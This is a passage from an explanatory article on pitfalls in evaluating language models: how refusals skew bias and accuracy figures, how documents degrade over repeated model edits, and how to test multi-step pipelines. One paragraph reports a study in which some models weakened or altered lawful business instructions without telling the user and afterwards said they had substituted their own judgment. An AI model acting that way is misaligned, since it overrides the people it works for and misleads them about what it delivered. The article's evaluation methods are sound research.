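HurtLex's ratios rose only by accident. The program that applied the list split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is a HurtLex entry, so every refusal matched. The score also depends on text length, so one match counts for much more in a seven-word refusal than in a long answer. When Kashif and colleagues deleted "can" from the list, the ratios with refusals included fell to 0.77 and 0.97. A researcher who saw the original 1.50 would have taken it as a sign of hateful language about North Koreans, when polite apologies had raised it.

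### Why judging one response at a time misses the gap

The Llama judge flagged 17 refusals. For 10 of them, its explanation named the refusal itself as a harm, because refusing gave the person worse service. But the judge applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans. It received one response at a time, with nothing to show whether a refusal was one of 20 or one of 43. Adding more judges wouldn't help, because they would lack that comparison too.

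Kashif and colleagues conclude that improving the judge alone would probably not solve the problem. This holds for a judge that looks for biased content, but a judge told to flag every refusal would raise the average for the group refused more often, much as HurtLex did. The average would then mix insulting answers with missing ones, and a reader couldn't tell which had caused a gap. It is simpler to do what Kashif and colleagues recommend and report, for each group, how often the model refused and how biased its answers were when it responded.

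Some responses were neither refusals nor plain answers. Among the answers about feelings, 28 of 160 about Americans opened with a disclaimer that the model was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Refusals showed the opposite pattern. Kashif and colleagues suggest a separate category for disclaimers followed by an answer, since counting them as refusals would shrink the gap in refusal rates and counting them as plain answers would hide the difference in disclaimers.

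### Unequal refusal in larger models

Earlier research found uneven refusals in larger models too. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, turned 800 harmful requests into templates and filled each one with 41 groups in turn, so that prompts from the same template differed only in the group they targeted. One prompt asked for a blog post arguing that a nationality did not deserve good education and healthcare. The researchers sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

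All three models refused requests about Mexicans more often than requests about most other nationalities, and refused requests about Americans, Canadians and French people less often. Among religious groups, requests about Jews and Muslims were refused most often and requests about Taoists least often. Requests about transgender people were also refused more often than requests about men and women in general, except by GPT-4o, where the differences by gender were not statistically significant.

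The gap Kashif and colleagues found meant that the models gave Americans less protection than Mexicans, because refusing to write an attack on a group protects it. With these gaps, the group refused more often is worse off, because refusing to advise on someone's housing leaves that person without help. A table of refusal rates by group therefore can't show who is worse off unless it also shows what the prompts asked for.

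### An invented example

If a model refuses some kinds of cases more often than others, the average of its answers can be distorted even if every answer is correct. In an invented example, an insurer asks a model to rate the risk at 100 sites from 1 to 10. The correct rating is 2 for each of 80 warehouses and 8 for each of 20 chemical plants, so the true average is 3.2. The model refuses to rate 15 of the chemical plants and rates the other 85 sites correctly, so the average of its ratings is about 2.4.

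| Treatment of the 15 refusals | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Removed | 2.35 |
| Counted as 0 | 2.00 |
| Replaced with the average for the five rated plants | 3.20 |
| Replaced with the lowest or highest possible rating | 2.15 to 3.50 |

Removing the refusals lowers the average by 0.85, although none of the remaining 85 ratings is wrong. If *y* is a site's true rating and *a* is 1 when the model answers and 0 when it refuses, the error from removing refusals is

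Cov(*a*, *y*) / mean(*a*)

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is zero when refusals are unrelated to risk, so losing 15 sites at random would not bias the average. Here the model refuses only high-risk sites, so the covariance is negative and the average is too low.

Using the five rated plants to fill the gaps gives the correct result in this example because all 20 plants are equally risky. If the model had refused the most dangerous ones, the result would still be too low. The range in the last row is valid even if the refused plants are riskier than the rated ones, but it is wide.

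*JudgeSense* (2026) reports such worst-case ranges for language-model judges. When asked to rate relevance, one judge declined a quarter of the items, while another declined none of them. Rewording a prompt can also change which items a judge answers, so a researcher who compares two wordings using only the completed ratings may be comparing different sets of items.

### Finding the refusals

A program has to find refusals before it can treat them separately. Kashif and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I can't", and initially missed 20 refusals, all concerning North Koreans, because Llama's output used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Correcting for this raised Llama's measured refusal rate for North Koreans on the questions about actions from 1.15 to 1.76 times the rate for Americans.

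Searches also catch answers that aren't refusals. On the questions about feelings, four of the 67 flagged responses were long, substantive answers that contained a refusal phrase. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), 118 of the 121 responses flagged for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite discussed the moral question and declined only to put it on a numerical scale, which made them unusable as ratings.

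A refusal can contain a number that looks like a valid rating. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) asked models to rate how people in particular societies view everyday behavior. GPT-5 refused only 0.24% of the time, but in some of those refusals it declined to rate the society and gave a general estimate instead. A program that extracted the first number in the response would have recorded that estimate as the society's rating. The study avoided this by accepting only responses that were just a number.

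### Removing refusals from an editing experiment

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether nine models shift the opinions in social media posts when asked to draft or improve them. Some of the original texts contained hate speech or other offensive language, and the models sometimes refused to edit them. The team used a language model to detect refusals, which they found worked better than searching for phrases.

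The detector, Llama 3.1 70B, decided whether each response could be a social media post. A post that moralized or argued against engaging with another post still counted as an edit. The detector judged every response twice, and Tsirtsis and colleagues removed the response if either verdict was "refusal". Without this step, the opinion-scoring program would have assigned positions on abortion or gun control to refusals, such as apologies.

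When asked to improve posts, eight of the models refused between 0.3% and 1.9% of the time, but gpt-oss-20b refused 8.9% of the time. Offensive posts caused the refusals, so excluding the refused posts left gpt-oss-20b with a milder set than the other models had. For example, if most of the offensive posts about feminism opposed it, and gpt-oss-20b would have softened those the most, its measured shift would be too small.

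Leaving out the refusals probably has a limited effect on the overall average. Opinions ran from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), and the main analysis excluded edits that switched a post's side, so an edit could move a post by at most 0.5. If the average shift was small, restoring 8.9% of the posts could change it by only about 0.04. The effect could be larger for a single topic if the refusals clustered there.

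Excluding edits that switched sides removed far more data. Gemma 3 12B turned 61% of posts against feminism into posts in favor of it. Tsirtsis and colleagues reasoned that few users would publish such an edit, but they repeated the analysis with these edits and found similar results.

They couldn't do the same with refusals, because a refusal contains no edited opinion to score. The right score to substitute depends on what the user does next. If the user publishes the original post, the shift is 0, so a study of how the feature affects public debate could include refusals as zeros. A study of how the model edits would be right to leave them out.

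### Choosing the denominator in advance

Counting refusals in the denominator and leaving them out can both be reasonable, so a researcher could pick whichever gives the better result. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, advises choosing before the experiment and reporting the refusal rate as a main result.

Koomullil tested a program that checks an answer against its sources and blocks the answer if the sources contradict it or give it too little support. To measure false blocks, he ran the program on unaltered answers to 225 questions. In 22 cases, the model had written "Insufficient information". Koomullil calls these abstentions refusals. He regarded blocking them as correct and left them out of the measurement.

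The table shows how much this decision matters if the program blocked all 22. The last two rows are calculated from the published rate.

| Treatment of the 22 abstentions | False blocks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 13 of 203 | 6.4% |
| Kept, with blocks counted as correct | 13 of 225 | 5.8% |
| Kept, with blocks counted as false | 35 of 225 | 15.6% |

Two of Koomullil's hypotheses required the program to catch at least 95% of planted contradictions, one with a false-block rate of at most 10% and the other with at most 15%. The program met both requirements with abstentions excluded, but would have failed both if blocks from abstentions had counted as false.

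Koomullil reports that an earlier version of the analysis miscounted abstentions, which distorted the rate by 24 percentage points. Counting 22 cases out of 225 differently can change the rate by at most 9.8 points, so that version must have had more abstentions or also differed in other ways. The correction is sensible, but he settled on the final rule only after seeing the problem in the earlier run, which makes it harder to trust than a rule chosen before any results.

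Studies that decide in advance how to count refusals can still choose different rules, so their scores aren't directly comparable. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) leaves refused runs out of its pass rate, while *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts them as failures in one of its security benchmarks. The choice between these rules moved Claude Fable 5 from second place to 94th on a science test. Readers can convert one kind of score into the other only if the study also reports how many runs ended in refusal.

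### What removal leaves out

Even when the refusal rate is published, the items a model answers may be easier or more one-sided than the original set. In *BioFirewall* (2026), models screened 200 items, of which 100 were stand-ins for toxins and 100 were harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin stand-ins and 18 of the harmless items, which left 29 and 82. If it had called every remaining item harmless, it would have been right 74% of the time, compared with 50% on a balanced set.

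A few refusals can also remove a lot of data when a score combines many answers. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave Llama a personality questionnaire 15 times, and Llama refused 37 of 1,500 questions, or 2.5%. The researchers discarded any questionnaire in which a personality score had fewer than 14 of 16 valid answers. This careful rule avoided inventing answers, but it removed five of the 15 questionnaires, or 33%.

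The loss is most serious when the refused material is the subject of the study. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) used language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, most often on the grounds that the survivors' accounts were too graphic. Explicit language and African American English also made refusals more likely, and one racial slur almost always led to one. A summary of the remaining material would therefore underrepresent the most violent experiences and some of the language survivors used to describe them. Neither reweighting nor a better average can recover a theme that appears only in the refused passages, so a person would have to read those passages.

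## Damage to documents over long chains of edits

A program that recognizes refusals can count the passages a model refuses to process. A number that changes while a model edits a file is harder to find, because the file still opens and looks complete. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of this damage builds up when a model edits the same document many times. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, measures ordinary errors rather than refusals, hedges or caveats, but it matters for pipelines because its method can detect damage that is small in an average call and large by the end of a run.

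### An edit followed by its inverse

Judging a model's edits normally requires an expert to prepare a correct version of the document for each edit. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only edits that a second edit can reverse. The model makes an edit, then receives the result and is told to do the opposite. If it makes no mistakes in this *round trip*, the final document matches the original, so any difference in content counts as damage.

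One of the documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a nonprofit. The first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and the second is to merge the files into one ledger in date order. Suppose the ledger lists $120 for web hosting, and the model writes $210 when it copies the entry into a new file. The model call for the second instruction doesn't include the original ledger, so the model puts $210 into the merged ledger. A program then compares the merged ledger with the original and finds the wrong amount.

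The next round trip starts from the damaged ledger and might convert the amounts to euros and back. Each call is a separate session with no record of earlier ones, and the instructions don't reveal that another call will reverse the edit. If *s* is the original document and *ŝ*ₖ is the version after *k* calls, the score is

sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₖ)

where sim measures how similar the content is, from 0% to 100%. The main experiment used ten round trips, or 20 calls.

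A character-by-character comparison would penalize harmless changes, so the researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients (40% of the score), the steps (40%) and the tips (20%). Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

The benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and subtitling. The main document in each set is 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, or up to about ten pages, and comes with five to ten reversible edits. The model also receives related files that it doesn't need, as it might when an office search returns too much.

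### Scores after 20 calls

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, and the table gives the average scores of five of them. The last column shows what the final score would be if every round trip kept the same share of the score as the first.

| Model | After 2 calls | After 10 calls | After 20 calls | At a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
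| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

The first three were the best models in the test, and they lost an average of 25% over 20 calls. The average loss across all 19 was about 50%. These percentages measure the drop in a document's score, not the share of its lines that were wrong. The researchers checked that deleting a tenth of a document lowered its score by at least a tenth, but the score could fall further.

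All five models did better than the constant rate predicts, probably in part because some documents are much easier to edit than others. An easy document can survive all 20 calls intact, which raises the average, just as clustered refusals affect fewer runs than evenly spread ones. Most documents also had fewer than ten different edits, so the model had to repeat some, and repeated edits did less damage.

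GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two calls, but Kimi K2.5 finished nearly 16 points ahead. A developer who tested each step once would have had no reason to prefer Kimi K2.5.

Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for a field if it scored at least 98% after 20 calls. At a constant rate, that allows a loss of only about 0.1% per call. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 1.6% per call in its first round trip, assuming both calls did equal damage. It met the standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python code was the only field in which most models met the standard (17 of 19).

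Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3% on science and engineering documents and 89.9% on everyday ones such as recipes. An insurer that tested a model only on tables of measurements might overestimate how well it preserves an inspector's written comments.

### A few large losses

Scores fall smoothly on average, but usually not for individual documents. Laban and colleagues called a round trip a critical failure if it lowered the score by at least 10 points. The table shows how common these failures were over 20 calls and how much they lowered scores. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

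| Model | Runs with a critical failure | Points lost to critical failures, per affected run | Points lost to smaller errors, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 50 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.7% | 54 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.2% | 48 | 6.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's average loss was 19%, but hardly any document lost close to that amount. More than 60% of its runs had no critical failure, while the others lost about half their score to such failures. Someone who tried the model on two or three files could easily conclude that it was safe.

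The failures also seem to be concentrated in particular documents or edits. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in 13.9% of first round trips. If every round trip had carried the same independent risk, about 78% of runs would have had at least one critical failure by the end, but only 55% did.

A model can damage a document by deleting content or by corrupting the content it keeps. To separate the two, the researchers counted items such as ledger entries before and after editing. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 80%, deletion accounts for 5 points of the loss and corruption for the other 15. By this measure, deletion caused 70% to 73% of the damage from the weakest models but only 22% to 27% of the damage from the two Claude models.

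The better models' errors are therefore harder to notice, because a file of the right length can still contain wrong entries. The count probably understates deletion somewhat, since a model that drops five entries and invents five others leaves the total unchanged.

### Document size, other files and tools

Several smaller experiments changed one condition at a time. The table gives GPT-5.4's scores. Only the first three rows use the full set of documents, so each of the other rows is best compared with the other row in its pair.

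| Condition | After 2 calls | After 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without irrelevant files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| 1,000-token documents | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 10,000-token documents | 90.1 | 59.9 |
| Varied edits | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Same edit every time | 94.0 | 87.1 |

Irrelevant files made almost no difference after two calls but lowered scores by 6.3 points after 20. The gap between the shortest and longest documents also grew during the run, from about 7 points to more than 31. The size experiment used only five fields with one document each, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the direction is clear. A short test on a short document with no irrelevant files would miss most of this damage.

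Varied edits also did more damage than repeated ones, by about 20 points after 20 calls. When the model performed the same edit and its inverse ten times, it did much of its damage early and the document changed little after that. A new kind of edit can introduce a new kind of error, so a pipeline that applies one fixed conversion every week may be safer than an assistant that takes a different request from each employee.

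Damage kept building up in longer runs, but more slowly. In this experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 72.9% after 20 calls and 58.7% after 100. The researchers reused the same edits throughout, so a run with 100 different requests might have scored lower.

Translation chains can also keep damaging a text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, small models translated English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. In Llama 3.1 8B's version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus received the fine. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock. News articles lost facts roughly four to five times as fast through Thai as through French, so the kind of edit matters as well as the number.

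All four models that Laban and colleagues tested with tools did worse than they did without them, by an average of 6 points after 20 calls. The models could read, write and delete files and run Python code, but they had no tool for replacing a single passage. To make a small change, they had to either write code, which can change one entry without rewriting the rest of the file, or write out the whole file again. GPT-5.4 relied on code in 45% of tasks and GPT-4.1 in only 10%.

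The researchers also left out edits that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the result shows only that basic tools didn't help with edits that require understanding the text. An agent with better editing tools might do better.

### What a round trip can miss

A round trip checks whether the original content survives, but not whether the first edit was right. Suppose the model files the hosting charge under travel expenses. When the second call merges all the files by date, the charge returns to its proper place and the ledger gets a perfect score. An accountant who used the travel file before the merge would have reported the wrong total.

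A model could score 100% by returning the document unchanged in both calls. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 edits. It classified 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts, so the high scores don't come mainly from skipped work. But it classified 16.7% of the edits as only partial attempts, and because a half-finished edit is usually easier to reverse, the scores may be slightly too high.

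The same review suggests that refusals caused little of the damage. The judge had no separate category for refusals, but unchanged documents, empty responses and unrelated output together made up only 3.0% of the edits. The model attempted 82.3% of the edits even in round trips that scored below 20%.

Errors can also cancel out. GPT-5.4's drops in score added up to an average of 32.7 points per run, but its final score was on average 28.5 points below the maximum. Some round trips must therefore have raised the score. This could happen if a model made a formatting mistake that the scoring program couldn't handle and corrected it in a later call. The final score would then not reflect a problem that had affected the file for part of the run.

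The method requires every edit to be reversible, which excludes much of what pipelines do. A summary can't be turned back into the full text, so the method can't test call 49 in the insurer's pipeline, where the hedge about corrosion disappeared. Some edits are reversible only with extra records. For example, a first instruction to reorder a report's sections may also require the model to save the original order in a separate file.

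In an experiment with photographs, the best of nine image models scored only 30.4% after 20 calls, and Laban and colleagues concluded that image models damage documents far more severely than text models do. But in one test, the model had to give green trees autumn colors and then make them spring-like green again. The second call had no record of the exact original shades, so even a flawless editor would lose points.

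### How closely the test resembles real work

Half of the calls in DELEGATE-52 undo the previous edit. People sometimes do this, such as when they convert a file for another program and later convert it back, but someone who had split a ledger and wanted the original would normally open a saved copy. Because the score covers each edit and its inverse together, it can't be used to tell how much damage ten ordinary edits would do without their inverses.

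Other features of the test may make it too easy. Its instructions specify the edit precisely, while real instructions are often vague. Real documents can also be much longer than ten pages, and larger documents were damaged more.

The round-trip test also has only one editor, so it can't reveal edits lost when someone else changes the document at the same time, however accurately the model copies text. *RevGuard* (2026) describes an agent that reads a paper in order to change its title. While it works, a co-author revises a section. The agent then saves its earlier copy of the whole file with the new title, which erases the revision. Nothing looks wrong, because the title is correct and the paper still compiles.

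Users report errors like those in the benchmark. In one account in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), someone asked for all the text in a document and received a mostly correct copy, but a paragraph in the middle contained another person's full name, address and phone number. This resembles the rare but severe failures that Laban and colleagues found, although it happened in a single call. Individual accounts can't show how common such errors are.

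Microsoft, which employs all three researchers, responded to discussion of the paper in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It described the benchmark as a stress test that doesn't measure a model's overall capability, task completion or user satisfaction. It put the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, which matches the range for the five highest-scoring models in the paper. For Python, the average loss was below 1%.

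Microsoft also pointed out that the tools in the experiment were simpler than those in commercial products, which can reduce damage by checking results and using software designed for a particular field. This is plausible, especially where a program can compare each new version with the last, but the note gives no measurements of how much such checks help. The paper concludes that current models are "unreliable delegates", but its experiments support this only for long runs in which nobody checks the document between edits.

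### Later models and deliberate changes

The scores are for models available by March 2026, and the leading ones have since been replaced. In the 16 months before then, scores after 20 calls rose quickly, from 14.7% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4. Current models would probably lose less than 25%, but we can't infer how much less from the earlier trend.

A different test suggests that the problem hasn't disappeared. *AVCodeEdit* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol and two other models audio and video projects to edit through code, with one new request in each of three rounds. By the third round, the projects passed only 88% to 92% of the checks for preserved source material that they had passed at first. More than 92% of the earlier edits survived, so the models tended to keep the changes users had asked for better than the material they were supposed to leave alone.

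These edits didn't have to be reversible, which makes the test more like ordinary work. *DocOps* (2026) also checks finished files directly and reports that agents can complete individual edits while losing track of the document as a whole. But someone has to specify what each finished file should contain. A developer could use round trips to look for damage across many documents with little effort, and check the most important edits directly.

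Some newer models also change content on purpose. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or a personnel policy. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without saying so in 42.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The average for the other 13 models was 5.8%. When challenged about 65 of these changes, the Claude models said in about three-quarters of cases that they had substituted their own judgment, though a model's later explanation of its behavior isn't always reliable.

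These were single calls, so the results don't show whether such changes build up over a run. Comparing the document before and after would flag both a softened payment term and a miscopied hosting charge, but better copying would fix only the miscopied charge. For deliberate changes, AlShikh holds that a model should either write what the user requested or keep its suggestions clearly separate from the draft. A program could then pass on the requested text and send the suggestions to a person.

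## Testing a whole pipeline

A round-trip test can measure how well a model preserves a ledger. To find out whether an inspector's doubts remain after 48 summaries and a merge, the insurer would need a separate test that traces the evidence from the report through every handoff to the recommendation.

### What component tests and end-to-end tests miss

Suppose a tester gives call 49 a set of 48 well-written paragraphs, and it merges them correctly. In a real run, it might receive 47 paragraphs and a refusal, or 48 paragraphs that all end with the same advice to consult an engineer. The component test misses both cases because testers tend to choose clean inputs.

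An end-to-end test uses the pipeline's real handoffs but judges only the final recommendation. If call 50 wrongly recommends declining cover, the tester learns that something went wrong, but not where among the 50 calls and 49 handoffs. A correct recommendation can also hide a fault, as when a safe plant gets its renewal even though the section on gas storage never reached call 50. *Litmus* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a formatting step masks an earlier error.

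Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that audits of deployed AI have the same gap. Audits of a single model or component overlook how effects combine, while audits of a finished application can record that something happened without showing why. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's AI service classifies this as a mental health crisis, and a language model writes a crisis response. The employee's passing stress ends up in a formal report, although no single component has clearly malfunctioned.

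Several organizations may run the parts of such a chain, and each typically sees and controls only its own. The insurer, for instance, can read its own handoffs but can't see inside the classifier that flagged the gas pages. Neumann and Singh therefore want audits to trace how components affect one another across company boundaries, as well as test models. They acknowledge that revealing the prompts behind a safety measure can help attackers get around it. Their paper argues for such audits but doesn't try one out, so it leaves open how much companies would have to share.

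### How QUIVER measures the spread of a change

Within one company's pipeline, a developer can measure these effects from recorded runs. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) compares two runs by calculating the distance between their outputs at each step, with a different calculation for each type of output. Two category labels have a distance of 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For two sets of documents, the distance is the share of their combined documents that appear in only one set. For free text, a small model turns each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance measures how much the two vectors differ in direction.

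Let *d*ᵢ be the distance between the two outputs of step *i*, and *d*ⱼ the distance at a step *j* that receives them. The *sensitivity* of that handoff is the average ratio

σᵢⱼ = E[*d*ⱼ / *d*ᵢ]

over pairs of runs in which *d*ᵢ is more than a tiny amount. A value above 1 means that step *j* amplifies changes, and a value below 1 means that it absorbs them. The *sensitivity matrix* lists this value for every handoff. Multiplying the values along a path estimates the effect of an early step on a late one. If the insurer's merge had a sensitivity of 0.5 and its recommendation step had 3, a change of 0.2 in one paragraph would become a change of about 0.3 in the recommendation.

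Sensitivity describes the size of a change but not how often it spreads. For that, Nilayam and Nayak use the *occurrence lift*:

λᵢⱼ = P(*d*ⱼ > 0 | *d*ᵢ > 0) − P(*d*ⱼ > 0 | *d*ᵢ = 0)

The lift is how much more likely step *j* is to change when step *i* has changed. A lift near 1 means step *j* changes almost only when step *i* does.

*Trajectory divergence* compares two whole runs. It has three parts:

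- *D*_iter = Σ |*c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ′|, where *c*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ′ are the numbers of times step *i* ran. It is above zero if, say, an agent searched the claims archive twice in one run and four times in the other.
- *D*_shape is the number of decision points at which the runs took different actions, such as sending a case to a person in one run and to call 50 in the other.
- *D*_output = Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, a weighted sum of the distances between outputs. It is above zero even if the runs differ only in wording.

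The *bifurcation threshold* of a step is the smallest change in its output that sends the run down a different path:

β(*i*) = inf{*d*ᵢ : *D*_shape > 0}

Here inf means the lower limit of the set. If the threshold is 0.25, smaller changes do not affect the path. Ordinary logs may contain few changes near the threshold, so a developer has to alter outputs deliberately and rerun the later steps.

*Distribution faithfulness* addresses the weakness of component tests. If *P* is the distribution of handoffs in real use and *Q* the distribution in the test set, the test is faithful when

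Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)) < δ

for some small limit δ. The sum is zero when the two distributions match and grows when real handoffs include things that are rare in the test set. If 2% of real handoffs contain a refusal and the test set has none, the sum is infinite.

In practice, Nilayam and Nayak used a simpler measure, the average distance between each step's real outputs and the expected outputs in the test data. A large distance can mean that the test data is out of date or that the step makes mistakes, so someone still has to investigate.

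### Results from more than 8,200 recorded runs

The researchers applied these measures to two assistants that companies already use (System P and System Q) and to a public pipeline that answers questions from HotpotQA. All the models ran with random word choice switched off. When System P received the same input twice, the two runs still differed in some way 92.4% of the time and took different paths 12.9% of the time.

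The table shows four of System P's handoffs. The rewriter rewords the user's question for the search step, and the signal analysis labels the kind of message.

| Handoff | Sensitivity (mean) | Median ratio | Occurrence lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter to search | 1.13 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Signal analysis to planner | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Planner to answer | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Search to answer | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

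A reworded question almost always changed the search results, but usually by less than the rewording itself. The mean sensitivity is above 1 because a minority of changes grew a lot, some by about seven times. A developer who looked only at the mean would miss that most changes are harmless. The multiplication rule predicts a sensitivity of 0.92 from signal analysis to the final answer (0.857 × 1.069), close to the measured value of 0.88.

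Very high sensitivities should be interpreted more cautiously. In System Q, the handoff from one early model to the search-results reranker had a sensitivity of 9.0, but the average distances at the two steps were 0.18 and 0.54, a ratio of only 3. Dividing by very small upstream changes can produce very large ratios, and the reranker's output may also vary even when its input doesn't change.

The researchers then changed individual outputs in System P. Swapping the rewriter's prompt altered the path in 37.5% of runs, and changing the label for the type of message altered it in 36.5%. The new prompt changed the search results, which flipped one category in an otherwise almost identical plan, whereas the new label changed the plan much more. The two problems need different repairs, but an end-to-end test would not distinguish them.

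The rise from 12.9% to 37.5% probably overstates the effect of the swap. The altered runs came from 115 inputs chosen because they were already close to taking another path, while the 12.9% covers all 500. The rewriter's threshold of about 0.25 is also only an upper limit, because most of the alterations were much larger.

By these measures, System Q's reranker was its most variable step, but most of that variation did not reach the final answer (a sensitivity of 0.34). The team removed the reranker as a result and reports that answers became better, steadier and faster, though it gives no figures. In System P, large gaps in the test data turned out to come from a setting that had doubled the number of retrieved passages from 10 to 20. The expected outputs covered at most half of those 20, so component tests would have shown failures in the steps that were really caused by a fault in the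 test.

The insurer would have to adapt the method for hedges. A general text comparison would rate "the readings suggest corrosion" and "the line is corroded" as almost the same, so losing the hedge might barely change the score. Nilayam and Nayak let developers choose their own distance for each field, and certainty could be a separate field. Low sensitivity can also indicate a problem. If deleting a hedge from the merged summary never changes call 50's recommendation, call 50 is ignoring hedges.

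### Well-formed output from damaged evidence

Many pipelines check only whether a program can read each output. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tested how misleading that check can be. The study used GLM-5.2 to process 60 cases based on consumer complaints, each in four versions. The model made a decision, audited it and handled an escalation in separate steps, for 720 calls in total. Rahman counted an output as well formed if a program could read it and find the required fields, and as successful if the model had also marked it as valid in one of those fields.

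| Evidence | Well formed: decision | Well formed: audit | Well formed: escalation | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | 42–52% |
| Compressed, with details lost | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0% |
| Parts missing | 58% | 68% | 53% | 0% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | 0% |

A dashboard that tracked only format would have shown an improvement when the evidence got worse, although the improvement was small enough to be chance when parts of the evidence were missing. The increase depends on an unusually poor starting point, since about half of the outputs from clean evidence were unreadable. Rahman doesn't conclude that damaged evidence generally improves formatting.

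The zeros are also less alarming than they look, because the model may have recognized the damage every time, as a careful reviewer would want. It marked all 85 readable outputs from clean evidence as valid and none of the 385 from damaged evidence. The audit step reported a problem in all 141 of its readable outputs on damaged evidence, although six also contained a sign of false assurance.

The escalation step did not recover from the damage in any of 112 readable outputs. Recovery might have required fetching the missing evidence or asking a person, and Rahman tested neither. Stopping safely might have been the best available response, but the scoring gave no credit for it. A pipeline test should therefore record separately whether the output is readable, whether the evidence is sufficient, and whether the pipeline should have stopped.

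### A test plan for the insurer

The plan below combines methods from these studies. Nobody has tried it as a whole, and all its results are invented to show how to read real ones.

The insurer collects 120 past inspection reports and asks its engineers what the pipeline should do with each. It should proceed to a recommendation in 60 cases and stop to ask a person in the other 60, perhaps because a relief line needs a second inspection or some pages are missing. Hedged findings and passages about toxic gas appear in both groups, so the pipeline can't choose the right response just by detecting them. The test needs both groups because a pipeline could otherwise get a perfect score by ignoring every warning or by never making a recommendation.

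The engineers decide how to score the pipeline before the first run. Gupta and colleagues point out that a rising abstention rate is good or bad depending on whether an abstention counts as a success. They also note that fallbacks can indicate a weak model in one system and proper caution in another.

The insurer then runs matched versions of the pipeline that differ in one behavior at one step. In one version, call 49 has an added instruction to keep each hedge attached to its finding. Another version keeps the original instruction but makes the program stop whenever a summary contains a refusal. If the insurer made both changes at once, it couldn't tell which had helped.

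*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) applied this design to 1,085 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair had the same task and model, but a program altered the agent's first tool call in one of them, for example by asking for the weather in Manchester instead of London. The result was wrong in 74.5% of the altered runs, compared with 52.4% of the unaltered ones. Only the altered run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the unaltered run was wrong in 47. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose results differ, shows that a split this uneven would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

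#### Counting hedges, refusals and decisions

For hedges, the engineers mark 400 uncertain findings that matter to a decision. After each step, they record whether each finding appears with its hedge, without it, or not at all. The survival rate is the share of findings still mentioned that have kept their hedge. It excludes omitted findings because leaving one out can be good summarizing. The engineers also need to report the number of omissions, because otherwise a pipeline could improve its rate by dropping doubtful findings.

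A word list can do some of this checking with little effort. The one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "possibly" and "unclear", and skips a word if a negation such as "not" appears in the three words before it. But it would miss the hedge about the relief line because it doesn't include "suggest", and it might count dates in May as hedges. It also can't show whether a surviving "may" still applies to the same finding, so a person or a side-by-side judge like Belem's would have to check.

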